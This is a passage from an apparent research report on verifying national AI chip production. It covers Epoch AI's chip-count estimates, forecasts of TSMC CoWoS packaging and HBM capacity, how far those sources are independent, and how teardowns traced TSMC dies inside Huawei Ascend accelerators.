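A TPU v7, the newest version in the January run, costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make on this estimate. At the midpoint of $5,050, a 50 percent margin gives a price of $10,100 and a 65 percent margin gives $14,400. The price therefore depends more on the margin, which can raise it by 43 percent across that range, than on the manufacturing cost, which can raise it by only 20 percent. Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs. The bank UBS put the margin on custom chips at 55 percent, and in early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion that it was as low as 45 to 50 percent. Outside estimates of the v7's price run from $8,000 to $13,000, and Epoch AI's median is $12,000.

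The mix of versions matters more for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips because the prices of TPU versions are further apart. Google's $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of the v6e, at $4,100 each, or one million of the v7. The uncertainty for 2025 is smaller than that range, because 87 percent of the 2.35 million TPUs Epoch AI counts between January and early November are v6e. But Google tends to switch production quickly from one version to the next, so a wrong guess about the date of a switch can badly distort the estimate for a single quarter. Google publishes little about the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts and analysts. A treaty body that used the same method would be basing any accusation against a state partly on private conversations.

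### AMD's share of its data-center revenue

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips together with revenue from its server CPUs. To estimate Instinct's quarterly revenue for 2024, Epoch AI used AMD's statement that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion that year and chief executive Lisa Su's statement that revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter. For the other quarters, Epoch AI assumed that Instinct's share of data-center revenue rose from about 30 percent at the start of the year to about 47 percent at the end.

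In the second quarter of 2025, export controls blocked AMD's China-only chip, and another model, the MI325X, sold poorly. Epoch AI estimated that Instinct's share had dropped to 25 to 40 percent of $3.24 billion, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. At an average price of about $14,000, that is 57,000 to 93,000 chips. For the following quarter, Epoch AI's methodology gives two ranges, 35 to 50 percent in the text and 40 to 53 percent in a table.

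The AI share of revenue is probably the largest source of error in AMD's total. Prices are also uncertain (Epoch AI allows $10,000 to $20,000 for an MI325X), but pricing errors for different models may offset each other. The count of any single model depends more on the product mix. Epoch AI thought the MI325X could have brought in 15% to 40% of Instinct revenue that quarter. Combining the lowest revenue and share with the highest price gives 6,000 chips, and the opposite combination gives 52,000. The simulation's 90% interval is narrower, at 16,000 to 43,600, because all three inputs are rarely at their extremes together.

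### How wide the intervals are

Epoch AI says that most of its intervals span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction from the median. It has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures, and their intervals are a good deal narrower. These are its estimates for some of the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025:

| Chip | Median | 90% interval | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|---|
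| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 | −15% to +18% |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 | −23% to +26% |
| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 | −53% to +53% |
| AMD MI350X | 36,000 | 27,000–47,000 | −25% to +31% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,000 | 8,000–36,000 | −59% to +81% |

In relative terms, the intervals are widest for chips that had just gone on sale or were being phased out, when the mix of chips sold is hardest to judge. These intervals matter least in absolute terms. The B300's interval spans 177,000 chips, more than eight times the AMD MI325X's median count.

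An interval allows only for the errors that the modeler thought of. For example, Epoch AI revised its TPU model in January 2026 after feedback from experts. It assumed that Google had moved to newer versions faster than Epoch had previously thought, and it lowered its range for Broadcom's margin. Its estimate of computing power rose by 36 percent, but its estimates of the number of TPUs and their total cost rose by 5.28 percent and 2.73 percent.

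Those figures differ so much because TPU versions vary widely in computing power per dollar. At Epoch AI's median prices, a billion dollars would buy:

| TPU version | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

Moving a billion dollars of spending from the v5e to the v6e cuts the number of chips it buys by a third and triples their total computing power. Moving it from the v5p to the v6e increases both. These shifts can largely cancel out in the chip count, but they all raise total computing power. The 36 percent change is smaller than the factor of 1.5 that Epoch AI allows for in most of its intervals. Still, it came from new opinions about the product mix, with no new figure from Google or Broadcom.

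More recent TPU sales show the same gap between chips and computing power. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 TPUs, up about 65 percent in one quarter. The January run put shipments in the third quarter of 2025 at about 780,000, so the number of chips barely changed over the year, while their computing power rose from 800,000 to two million H100-equivalents. The two quarters may not match exactly. Broadcom's latest results before You's estimate covered the three months to August 2 (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*), so the estimate either follows Broadcom's fiscal quarter or includes some forecasting. A state that declared only a total number of TPUs could truthfully have reported almost no growth over that year.

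## How analysts and the trade press estimate packaging and memory capacity

Nearly all the chips counted so far needed CoWoS packaging and HBM, both of which have been scarce. The supply of either can therefore be used to estimate the maximum number of AI chips the industry could have made, without guessing what Nvidia or Broadcom charges. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so market researchers, banks and the Taiwanese trade press estimate it using information from TSMC's suppliers and customers.

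### Where the figures come from

In May 2026 TSMC forecast that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Over five years, that would multiply capacity by at least 1.8⁵, or about 19. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers per month in 2027, as several forecasters expect, it was at most about 10,600 in 2022. This fits the usual estimate of 13,000 to 16,000 for the end of 2023. TSMC gave no starting figure, so the growth rate can only rule out forecasts that are badly wrong.

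Most estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity start with the companies that make its packaging machines. In March 2024, the Taiwanese financial news site MoneyDJ heard from unnamed sources that TSMC had begun a new round of orders for delivery in the fourth quarter. It concluded that capacity could pass 40,000 wafers per month by the end of the year, compared with the 35,000 the market expected (TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024)). By October, MoneyDJ's sources said that TSMC had told toolmakers which machines it needed for 2026 and had ordered them. According to TrendForce, growth had originally been expected to slow somewhat in 2026, with capacity reaching around 100,000 to 120,000 wafers per month. Another report from late 2024 gave a figure as high as 150,000. TechSpot thought that report's sources probably included GPTC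 and Scientech, which make wet-processing machines for TSMC.

Delivery times limit how far ahead such evidence can support a forecast. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), so TSMC must have ordered any machine that ships by the end of December 2026 by about the end of May. Forecasters in July could therefore use orders already placed to estimate capacity at the end of 2026, but not at the end of 2027, because TSMC had yet to divide the next round of orders among its suppliers.

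A building's floor area sets an upper limit on its capacity. When TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan, industry sources expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to rise to 60,000 wafers per month in 2025 and 70,000 to 80,000 in 2026 (Chen and Shen, *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*). Supply-chain sources later estimated the building had room for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers per month, but doubted TSMC would use all of it for CoWoS (TrendForce, *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024)). Some analysts also visit the sites. Aletheia Capital, a research firm in Singapore, went to all of TSMC's new plants in Taiwan before publishing its view of the expansion (TechNews, *台積電將迎接第二波強勁成長加速期，外資力挺目標價 3,500 元* (2026)).

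Customers' bookings help analysts estimate each customer's share of total capacity. DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* cites equipment suppliers. One newsletter forecast that Nvidia would account for 63 percent of demand in 2025. Epoch AI later used chip sales and inventories to estimate Nvidia's share of capacity at 58.5 percent, which is reasonably close.

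Banks combine this evidence with their own models of TSMC's business. Morgan Stanley noted that TSMC had decided to add 20,000 wafers per month of 3 nm production after Nvidia's chief executive visited Taiwan to secure capacity for Rubin. The extra dies would need packaging, so the bank, which also cited an industry survey, raised its CoWoS forecast from 100,000 to at least 120,000–130,000 (iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*). In July 2026, Mizuho raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000 because demand for server CPUs was climbing (TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026)).

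### Who publishes them and what they sell

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese publisher, sells news subscriptions, research reports, briefings at clients' offices and consulting. Its reporters and its researchers publish separate forecasts, which can differ widely. In mid-2025 the research arm expected TSMC to have capacity for 88,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026, because it thought shipments of Nvidia's high-end GPUs were slowing (DIGITIMES). A year later, the company's reporters gave a figure of about 130,000.

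TrendForce also sells market research, but much of what people quote from it comes from its free news service, which summarises other outlets and operates independently of the research team. A forecast credited to TrendForce may therefore have come from a newspaper. The research team also publishes forecasts. For example, it expects TSMC to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60 percent by 2027.

SemiAnalysis sells a newsletter and industry models, including a Foundry Model that covers contract chipmakers. Its article *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) gave paying readers quarterly CoWoS and HBM figures for 14 companies and business units, including Nvidia and SK Hynix. Counterpoint Research sells market data, including the HBM market share estimates that Epoch AI uses.

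Banks write for clients who buy and sell shares, so their reports usually include a rating and a target price. The public mostly learns of these reports through short press summaries that leave out the model behind the estimates. A journalist may know that Mizuho now expects 140,000 wafers without knowing how many machines the bank assumed.

### From a newspaper to a simulation

On December 13, 2024, TrendForce's news service summarised an article in Taiwan's *Commercial Times*. The newspaper cited unnamed institutional investors, who expected TSMC's capacity to reach 70,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 at the end of 2026.

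Around the end of that month, the newsletter SEMI Vision gave ranges of 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 for 2026. It described the same plants in much the same words as the newspaper, including the date of one building's permit and the estimate of floor area in Tainan. It gave no method for the ranges, and it is unclear where the 110,000 came from. Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, brought the newsletter to a wider audience. On January 3, 2025, SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* printed the same ranges and customer shares and attributed them only to "industry insights".

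Epoch AI then used the numbers as data; its capacity ranges for the end of each year from 2023 to 2026 are identical to the newsletter's. It credits SemiWiki for all four, along with TrendForce for 2025 and DIGITIMES for 2026. Epoch AI estimates each month's capacity by drawing a straight line between year-ends. This gives a supply of 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers for the chips sold in 2025. Epoch AI's finding that the four big American designers took over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity depends on this supply figure. In its more detailed model, their share for 2025 is about 87 percent.

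SEMI Vision marked its 2025 figure with an "e" for estimate, but Epoch AI lists it beside the figures for earlier years without the mark, which makes the forecast look firmer. A simulation also uses the range of 65,000 to 75,000 to set how wrong the figure could be, although nobody had explained why it had those limits. MoneyDJ had forecast 80,000 for 2025. If that was right, TSMC could have packaged about 9 percent more wafers that year than the middle of Epoch AI's range implies, and the four designers' share would be about 80 percent instead of 87.

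The middle of the range seems to have been about right. In July 2026, toolmakers put 2025 capacity at 70,000, based on what TSMC had told them. However, Epoch AI's results suggest that the figures for early 2025 may be slightly off. It estimates that the four designers used 99 percent of capacity in the first quarter, leaving 1 percent for everyone else. SEMI Vision expected Intel and smaller customers to account for 5 percent of demand over the year. Either TSMC had slightly more capacity than Epoch AI assumed, or the designers used slightly less than it estimated.

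### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The forecasts below are for TSMC alone, and those for 2026 have changed a great deal. They include a target of 125,000 reported by Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, and a figure from toolmakers that the Chinese finance site 东方财富网 took from DIGITIMES for *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The newest is in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of a TechNews story.

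| Published | Wafers per month in 2026 | Forecaster and where reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 70,000–80,000 | Industry sources, in Chen and Shen |
| Before October 2024 | 100,000–120,000 | Original expectation, as recalled in TrendForce |
| Late 2024 | 140,000–150,000 | Unnamed suppliers, in TechSpot |
| December 2024 | 90,000 | Institutional investors, in TrendForce |
| Around the end of 2024 | 90,000–110,000 | SEMI Vision, in Nenni |
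| Mid-2025 | 88,000 | Researchers at DIGITIMES |
| Late 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | Morgan Stanley, in iTiger |
| March 2026 | 125,000 | IDC, in Zeng |
| June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Institutional investors, in TrendForce |
| July 2026 | 140,000 | Mizuho, in TechNews |
| July 2026 | Over 130,000 | Toolmakers, in 东方财富网 |
| September 2026 | 130,000 | TechNews, in AsiaAI.FYI |

Some of these forecasts are for the end of 2026, while others, including Mizuho's, give only the year. Those published since late 2025 are all between 120,000 and 140,000, so Epoch AI's range of 90,000 to 110,000 is out of date. The toolmakers said TSMC had originally planned 110,000. Epoch AI's published estimates stop at the end of 2025, so the old range has not yet affected them.

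If TSMC's packaging capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 100,000 wafers per month during 2026, the company could have packaged 1.02 million wafers that year. If capacity rose to 130,000 instead, it could have packaged 1.2 million. A verifier who still used the older, lower estimate could accept a declaration that left out 180,000 wafers.

A DIGITIMES forecast for 2027 gives a rough idea of how many chips that is. *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts 26 million high-end AI accelerators that year, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent, or 22.3 million. If TSMC's capacity rises from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers per month during 2027, it can package about 1.98 million wafers that year, which gives about 11 accelerators per wafer. At that rate, 180,000 wafers would hold about two million accelerators. The real number per wafer is probably higher, since some wafers will carry other products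 and some capacity will sit idle.

#### TSMC alone or the whole industry

In the same forecast, outside firms such as ASE and Amkor, which package chips for many manufacturers, package the other 3.7 million accelerators, about one in seven. In June 2026, institutional investors expected such firms to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers per month to TSMC's 120,000 to 140,000, for a total approaching 200,000. The total reaches 200,000 only at the top of both ranges, and the midpoints add up to 185,000. The sum could also count some wafers twice if an outside firm only finishes packages that TSMC started.

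Readers can easily confuse worldwide capacity figures with figures for TSMC alone. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES forecast worldwide capacity for CoWoS and similar methods at 1.313 million wafers for 2026. That is about 109,000 per month, which looks like one of the forecasts for TSMC. But the same forecast implied that TSMC's capacity would grow from about 70,000 to 88,000 wafers per month over the year, or roughly 950,000 wafers in total, leaving more than a quarter of worldwide capacity to other firms.

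A Taiwanese declaration would cover ASE's plants in Taiwan as well as TSMC's. A verifier who compared it with a forecast for TSMC alone would underestimate total output and might miss an omission as large as ASE's entire Taiwanese output.

#### CPUs on the packaging lines

Until recently, nearly all CoWoS capacity went to AI chips, but that is starting to change. JPMorgan raised its forecasts of the industry's CoWoS capacity for 2027 and 2028 by 4 and 6 percent, partly because outside packagers were expanding faster, mostly for CPUs (中金在线's *大行评级丨小摩：预期台积电明年下半年起加快SoIC产能扩张，评级“增持* (2026)). Morgan Stanley expects processors for AI agents to increase AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's (Yang's *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (2026)). As more CPUs use CoWoS, a chipmaker that declares fewer AI chips than its packaging capacity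 allows will be able to attribute the difference to CPUs, as it could with logic wafers.

#### Targets that read like output

Many headlines don't distinguish between a target, capacity and output. A DIGITIMES headline in July 2026 put CoWoS "output" at 200,000 wafers or more in 2027, while the Chinese summary of the same story described a capacity target. Multiplying 200,000 by twelve would overstate what TSMC can package in 2027 by about a fifth. The summary also says that capacity for the end of 2026 "finally" broke through 130,000, although that date was more than five months away.

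In November 2026, 三立新聞網's *2027年晶圓、封裝還會旺？* reported that investors expected TSMC's monthly capacity to reach 220,000 wafers by "year-end". The story is about the outlook for 2027, but readers could mistake "year-end" for December 2026. It also mentions CoWoS and another packaging method, SoIC, just before the figure, so the 220,000 may not all be CoWoS wafers.

Capacity is close to output when every line is full. TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was looser a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the share of capacity used by the four big designers fell from 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 83 percent in the second, as TSMC added lines faster than they could fill them.

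### Memory

Estimates of HBM supply depend less on anonymous sources because the memory makers disclose some of their sales. Epoch AI takes one company's HBM revenue and divides it by that company's estimated share of the market:

global HBM revenue = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ its market share

For example, Epoch AI estimates the whole HBM market at $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Micron reported HBM revenue of nearly $2 billion for its fiscal fourth quarter, which fits that estimate if Micron had about 21 percent of the market. Micron doesn't publish its share, and Epoch AI relies on Counterpoint's estimates of it. At 19 percent, the same revenue would mean a market of $10.5 billion, and at 23 percent, $8.7 billion. An error of two percentage points in the share therefore changes the market estimate by about a tenth.

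The periods also differ by a month, because Micron's fiscal quarter ran from June to August and the calendar quarter from July to September. In Epoch AI's estimates, the market grew by about 20 percent between the second and third quarters, so a one-month shift would change the market's size by about 6 percent.

SK Hynix requires an extra step because it has tended to report HBM revenue as a share of its revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM. It put that share at roughly 30 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 percent in the fourth. Epoch AI multiplies DRAM revenue by this share to get HBM revenue, then divides the result by SK Hynix's share of the HBM market. If the true fourth-quarter share was anywhere from 38 to 42 percent, that alone would add an error of up to 5 percent in either direction.

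Epoch AI checks its quarterly estimates against annual totals. Its estimates add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025. Micron has put the market at about $18 billion and $35 billion for those years, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. The close match is limited evidence that the quarterly estimates are right, because Epoch AI chose them with the annual totals in mind. Micron also supplied both the annual totals and some of the quarterly revenue, so if it defined the market too broadly, the check would not reveal the mistake.

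The quarterly estimates are still better than splitting the year evenly. An even split of $35 billion gives $8.75 billion per quarter, which is 35 percent above Epoch AI's estimate for the first quarter of 2025 and 22 percent below its estimate for the fourth. Shipments reportedly fell in early 2025, so a verifier who expected smooth growth could have mistaken a real drop for undeclared production.

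To estimate the number of chips from memory revenue, analysts need the price per gigabyte of each generation of HBM and the amount of memory in each chip. A B300 has 288 gigabytes and an H100 has 80, so the memory in one B300 would be enough for more than three H100s. An important limitation for a treaty is that the market shares, and every total calculated with them, would leave out a state's memory factory if Counterpoint didn't know about it.

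### Shared errors and the reasons to be right

Twelve forecasts in a table look like twelve pieces of evidence, but several may have come from the same few toolmakers. Averaging helps much less when forecasters share sources. If each of n forecasts has a typical error of σ, and ρ measures how far their errors move together (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), the typical error of the average is:

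error of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

If five forecasts are each off by about 15 percent, their average is off by about 7 percent when their errors are independent, but by nearly 14 percent when the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8. In the second case, the other four forecasts add almost nothing to the first. Nobody has measured this correlation for CoWoS forecasts, but it is probably high, because the reports often quote one another. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited TrendForce, which had cited supply-chain sources and local media, and TSMC had not confirmed the story. A verifier would do better to trace each figure to its original source and count that source once.

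The people at the start of the chain often have something to gain from high estimates. Toolmakers benefit when investors expect large orders, and TSMC may give them generous targets so that they prepare enough machines. Analysts who recommend a share have a reason to publish forecasts that support the recommendation. After visiting the new plants, Aletheia Capital said that the market was underestimating TSMC's growth, repeated its advice to buy and raised its target price to NT$3,500. JPMorgan's higher capacity forecast also came with a favourable rating. These forecasts may still be right, and the low forecasts of 2024 and 2025 did have to be raised. But the incentives mostly push estimates upward, so averaging the estimates would not cancel out the bias.

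The firms also have good reasons to be accurate. Investors who lose money on an inflated forecast can switch to a rival firm. Chip designers and toolmakers use the same research to plan their spending, and some of them know enough about TSMC's orders to notice a wrong number. Readers can also check a forecast within a year or so, when Nvidia and the toolmakers report their sales, though these incentives don't establish how accurate past forecasts have been.

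An investor who buys these estimates mostly cares about growth, but a verifier needs to know total capacity. An analyst who puts TSMC's capacity 10 percent too low every year will still get its growth rate right and may keep every client. The same error would have left a verifier's count about 120,000 wafers short in 2026, or more than a million AI chips.

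## What taking chips apart shows about who made them

Revenue and capacity figures help an outsider estimate how many chips a factory made, but they don't show who ended up with them. The factory's own records may also be wrong about this if a customer lied. A laboratory can check some of this information by buying a finished chip and taking it apart, which is called a teardown. Chip companies have long paid for teardowns to study rivals' products and look for patent infringement. In 2024, a teardown led to the discovery that AI chip dies TSMC had made for one Chinese company, possibly millions of them, had ended up with another, Huawei.

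### How a laboratory takes a chip apart

Analysts usually start by X-raying the package, which leaves the chip intact and shows how many processor dies and memory stacks it contains and how they connect. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, has two processor dies of the kind used in the older Ascend 910B.

Technicians then remove the package's lid and dissolve or grind away the material around the dies. They measure the length and width of each die under a microscope, photograph it, and strip off its wiring layer by layer to expose the blocks of circuitry underneath. The arrangement of these blocks, called the floorplan, identifies the design.

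Many dies carry tiny lettering, such as the designer's name, a part number and a year. The year usually refers to the design, so a die made five years later may show the same year. Markings on memory dies can identify the manufacturer and the generation. A code on the outside of the package often gives the week of assembly, but the dies inside may have spent years in storage before that.

Photographs and markings are weaker evidence of which factory made a die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reported on die photographs showing that the Ascend 910B had fewer cores than the 910, and attributed the 910B to SMIC, China's leading foundry. But TechInsights, a Canadian teardown firm, later found a TSMC die in the 910B it examined.

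To identify the factory, a laboratory cuts a thin slice through the die and examines it under an electron microscope. Analysts measure the spacing of the transistors and wires and the area of a single memory cell, count the wiring layers, and compare the results with chips whose maker they know. TSMC and SMIC both have a "7 nm" process, but the name does not refer to a measurement, and the two processes differ in their details. Someone hiding a chip's origin could grind the logo off the die, but would have to change the manufacturing process to alter the transistor spacing.

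TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* describes a July 2024 study of this kind. The study identified the original Ascend 910 as made with N7+, a version of TSMC's 7 nm technology, and covered the chip's wiring layers, memory cells and likely manufacturing cost.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

TSMC says that it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, when American export controls took effect that barred it from doing so. In October 2024, Bloomberg (2024), citing anonymous sources, reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's best AI accelerators and found a TSMC-made processor inside. According to The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024), TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC told the American government. TSMC soon confirmed that it had alerted the government (Taipei Times, 2024).

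The finding did not show how Huawei got the die. heise online's *Surprise* listed three possibilities: Huawei had stored it since 2020, TSMC was still supplying Huawei directly or through someone else, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's technology unusually well. TechInsights had already traced a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, to SMIC, so it knew what SMIC's work looked like. That makes the third explanation less likely but doesn't help much in choosing between the other two. Huawei denied that it had ever launched the 910B.

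Claims Journal (2025), carrying a Reuters report, says that the die matched a chip TSMC had made to order for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. Sophgo had denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the teardown, and in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei.

An analyst could not have detected this from TSMC's accounts. The House Select Committee on China (2026) reports that TSMC supplied Sophgo with roughly $500 million of wafers in 2023 and 2024, which is about 0.3 percent of TSMC's revenue of about $159 billion over those two years. Even an analyst who noticed the orders would have found nothing missing, because the wafers were real and TSMC had recorded the sale, but Sophgo's account of whom they were for was false.

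A production declaration could have had the same fault. TSMC would have included the wafers in its total and named Sophgo as the buyer, believing both entries to be true. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that front companies could also lie to chipmakers about a chip's specifications. If a chipmaker believed the lie, it might not declare the customer's dies as AI chips.

The teardown needed TSMC's records to be useful, and a treaty body might not be able to count on the same cooperation. It could ask each manufacturer to deposit a sample of every advanced die it makes, along with the floorplan and the customer's name. An inspector who later found an unfamiliar die could check it against the deposited samples without asking the company under suspicion. Chip designers would probably resist, because their floorplans are valuable secrets.

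### The memory inside the 910C

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the newer 910C. According to Notebookcheck, the chip contained a TSMC die and older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC responded that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer or more advanced product. If so, the second teardown was evidence that Huawei was using up old stock, not that TSMC was still supplying it.

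Particle News identifies the memory as HBM2E and reports that both Korean suppliers say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. Their statements can be true even though Huawei has their memory. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites industry sources who said Huawei had stockpiled memory mostly from Samsung, possibly through shell companies.

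In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Samsung directly sent 11.4 million HBM stacks to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of new American controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Those sales could have been legal. A maker's mark on a memory stack is good evidence of who made it, but whether anyone broke the law depends on when it was sold and to whom. A manufacturing date after the deadline would be stronger evidence of a violation. Patel and colleagues also describe a later scheme in which suppliers shipped HBM to China attached to chips that didn't work.

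### What the authorities did

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nm or better to China. By April 2025, according to the Reuters report, TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, which for Sophgo's $500 million would be $1 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, imposed the maximum in another case, $252 million for shipments worth $126 million. But in August 2026, nearly two years after the teardown, Moolenaar was still calling TSMC's penalty "potential".

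The rules changed faster, with the Bureau of Industry and Security issuing *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) in January 2025, less than three months after the finding. Under it, manufacturers must presume that a chip made on a 16 nm or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip unless an exception applies. The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes one exception, for chips that an approved packaging company attests have fewer than 30 billion transistors. From 2027, somewhat higher limits apply to chips without HBM.

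A teardown can test such an attestation. Nvidia's A100, also made with TSMC's 7 nm technology, has about 54 billion transistors on an 826 mm² die, or 66 million per square millimeter. CSIS gives the area of the 910B's die as 665.61 mm². At the A100's density, it would have about 44 billion transistors, well over the limit. The estimate is rough, but a laboratory that knew only the die's area and process node could question a claim of 30 billion.

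In November 2026 the American government tightened the rule again. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, reports that the change restricted the exemption based on packaging companies' confirmations, and that Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese customers until they could get licenses. Manufacturers can no longer infer a chip's performance from the customer's specifications, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. In its annual report the year before, TSMC had complained that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the finished products, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025).

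### From one die to an estimate of quantity

One dismantled accelerator is evidence of at least one diverted die, but the estimates in the millions needed other information. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number that matched Sophgo's design at nearly 3 million, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million.

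With the die area, an outsider can compare these numbers with the $500 million in wafer sales. If a 7 nm wafer cost $10,000, Sophgo would have bought 50,000 wafers. By the formula given earlier, each wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665.61 mm², the same number that CSIS reached, so the order would have contained about 4 million dies, including defective ones. An outsider who knew only that the die was between 400 and 800 mm² could have estimated only that the order contained between 3.2 million and 7.2 million.

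With the area settled, yield becomes the main uncertainty, along with the wafer price. The number of working dies would be 2 million at a yield of 50 percent and 2.9 million at about 73 percent. CSIS reports that about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when the company moved its GPUs to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. A smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the relationship is:

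yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

For the A100's 8.26 cm², a yield of 41.5 percent implies 0.106 defects per square centimeter. The same rate gives the Ascend die a yield of 49 percent, or just under 2 million working dies from the order. To get 2.9 million, TSMC would need to have cut its defect rate by more than half since 2020. That is plausible for a process with several more years of production behind it, so the officials' figure and the higher estimates could both fit the same order. (The $500 million and the 2.9 million both come from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation of either.)

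Identifying the factory also affects the quantity estimate. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield on the same product at about 20 percent, or 16 working dies per wafer. At that yield, an analyst who believed SMIC had made 2 million of these dies would infer that it had used 125,000 wafers. CSIS reports that SMIC produces 20,000 7 nm wafers per month, so this would be more than six months of its entire 7 nm production. The teardown therefore corrected an error about China's manufacturing capacity as well as one about TSMC's customer.

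Two million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, but CSIS's industry sources said that only about 75 percent survived packaging, which would leave 750,000. Memory supply also limits production. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. That is about eight stacks per package, which anyone with an X-ray of the chip could check.

### Chips that no laboratory receives

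TechInsights may have needed only one accelerator because TSMC dies were so common in Huawei's products. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei relied on them through 2024 and 2025, while SMIC was still increasing its production. A rarer component would be much easier to miss. If a share p of a product's units contains a die of hidden origin, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n units is:

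chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one unit in twenty contained the hidden die, taking apart ten units would find it only 40 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance would require 59 units, which the laboratory would destroy or badly damage. These figures also assume a random sample, which outsiders cannot draw. They get whatever units a customer or reseller is willing to part with, and a manufacturer could send its questionable chips only to buyers it trusts.

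A state could go further and keep undeclared chips in government data centers. Even commercial products can take a long time to reach a laboratory. TSMC was supplying Sophgo in 2023, but TechInsights' finding did not become public until October 2024, by which time Huawei had probably received most of the dies. Patel and colleagues also believe that TSMC has made server processors and networking chips for Huawei through shell companies. Teardowns could test that claim if someone obtained the right chips.

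Teardowns are also poorly suited to detecting undeclared chips from a declared factory. If TSMC declared a million chips of some design and made 1.1 million, the extra 100,000 would have the same floorplan and transistor spacing as the rest. A laboratory might not be able to tell which country they came from, since TSMC tries to reproduce the same process at different plants. To identify the extra chips, the laboratory would need markings specific to each chip and a record of which ones TSMC had declared.

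## Customs records and equipment shipments

Most AI chips cross at least one border before anyone uses them. South Korean firms send memory to Taiwan, and Taiwanese firms send finished boards and servers to the United States, some of them through Mexico. Exporters and importers must declare these goods to customs. The resulting trade statistics are a rough check on production for a country like Taiwan, which exports most of the AI chips it makes. If Taiwan exported more chips in a year than it had declared making or holding in stock, its declaration would be wrong.

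### How a shipment becomes a statistic

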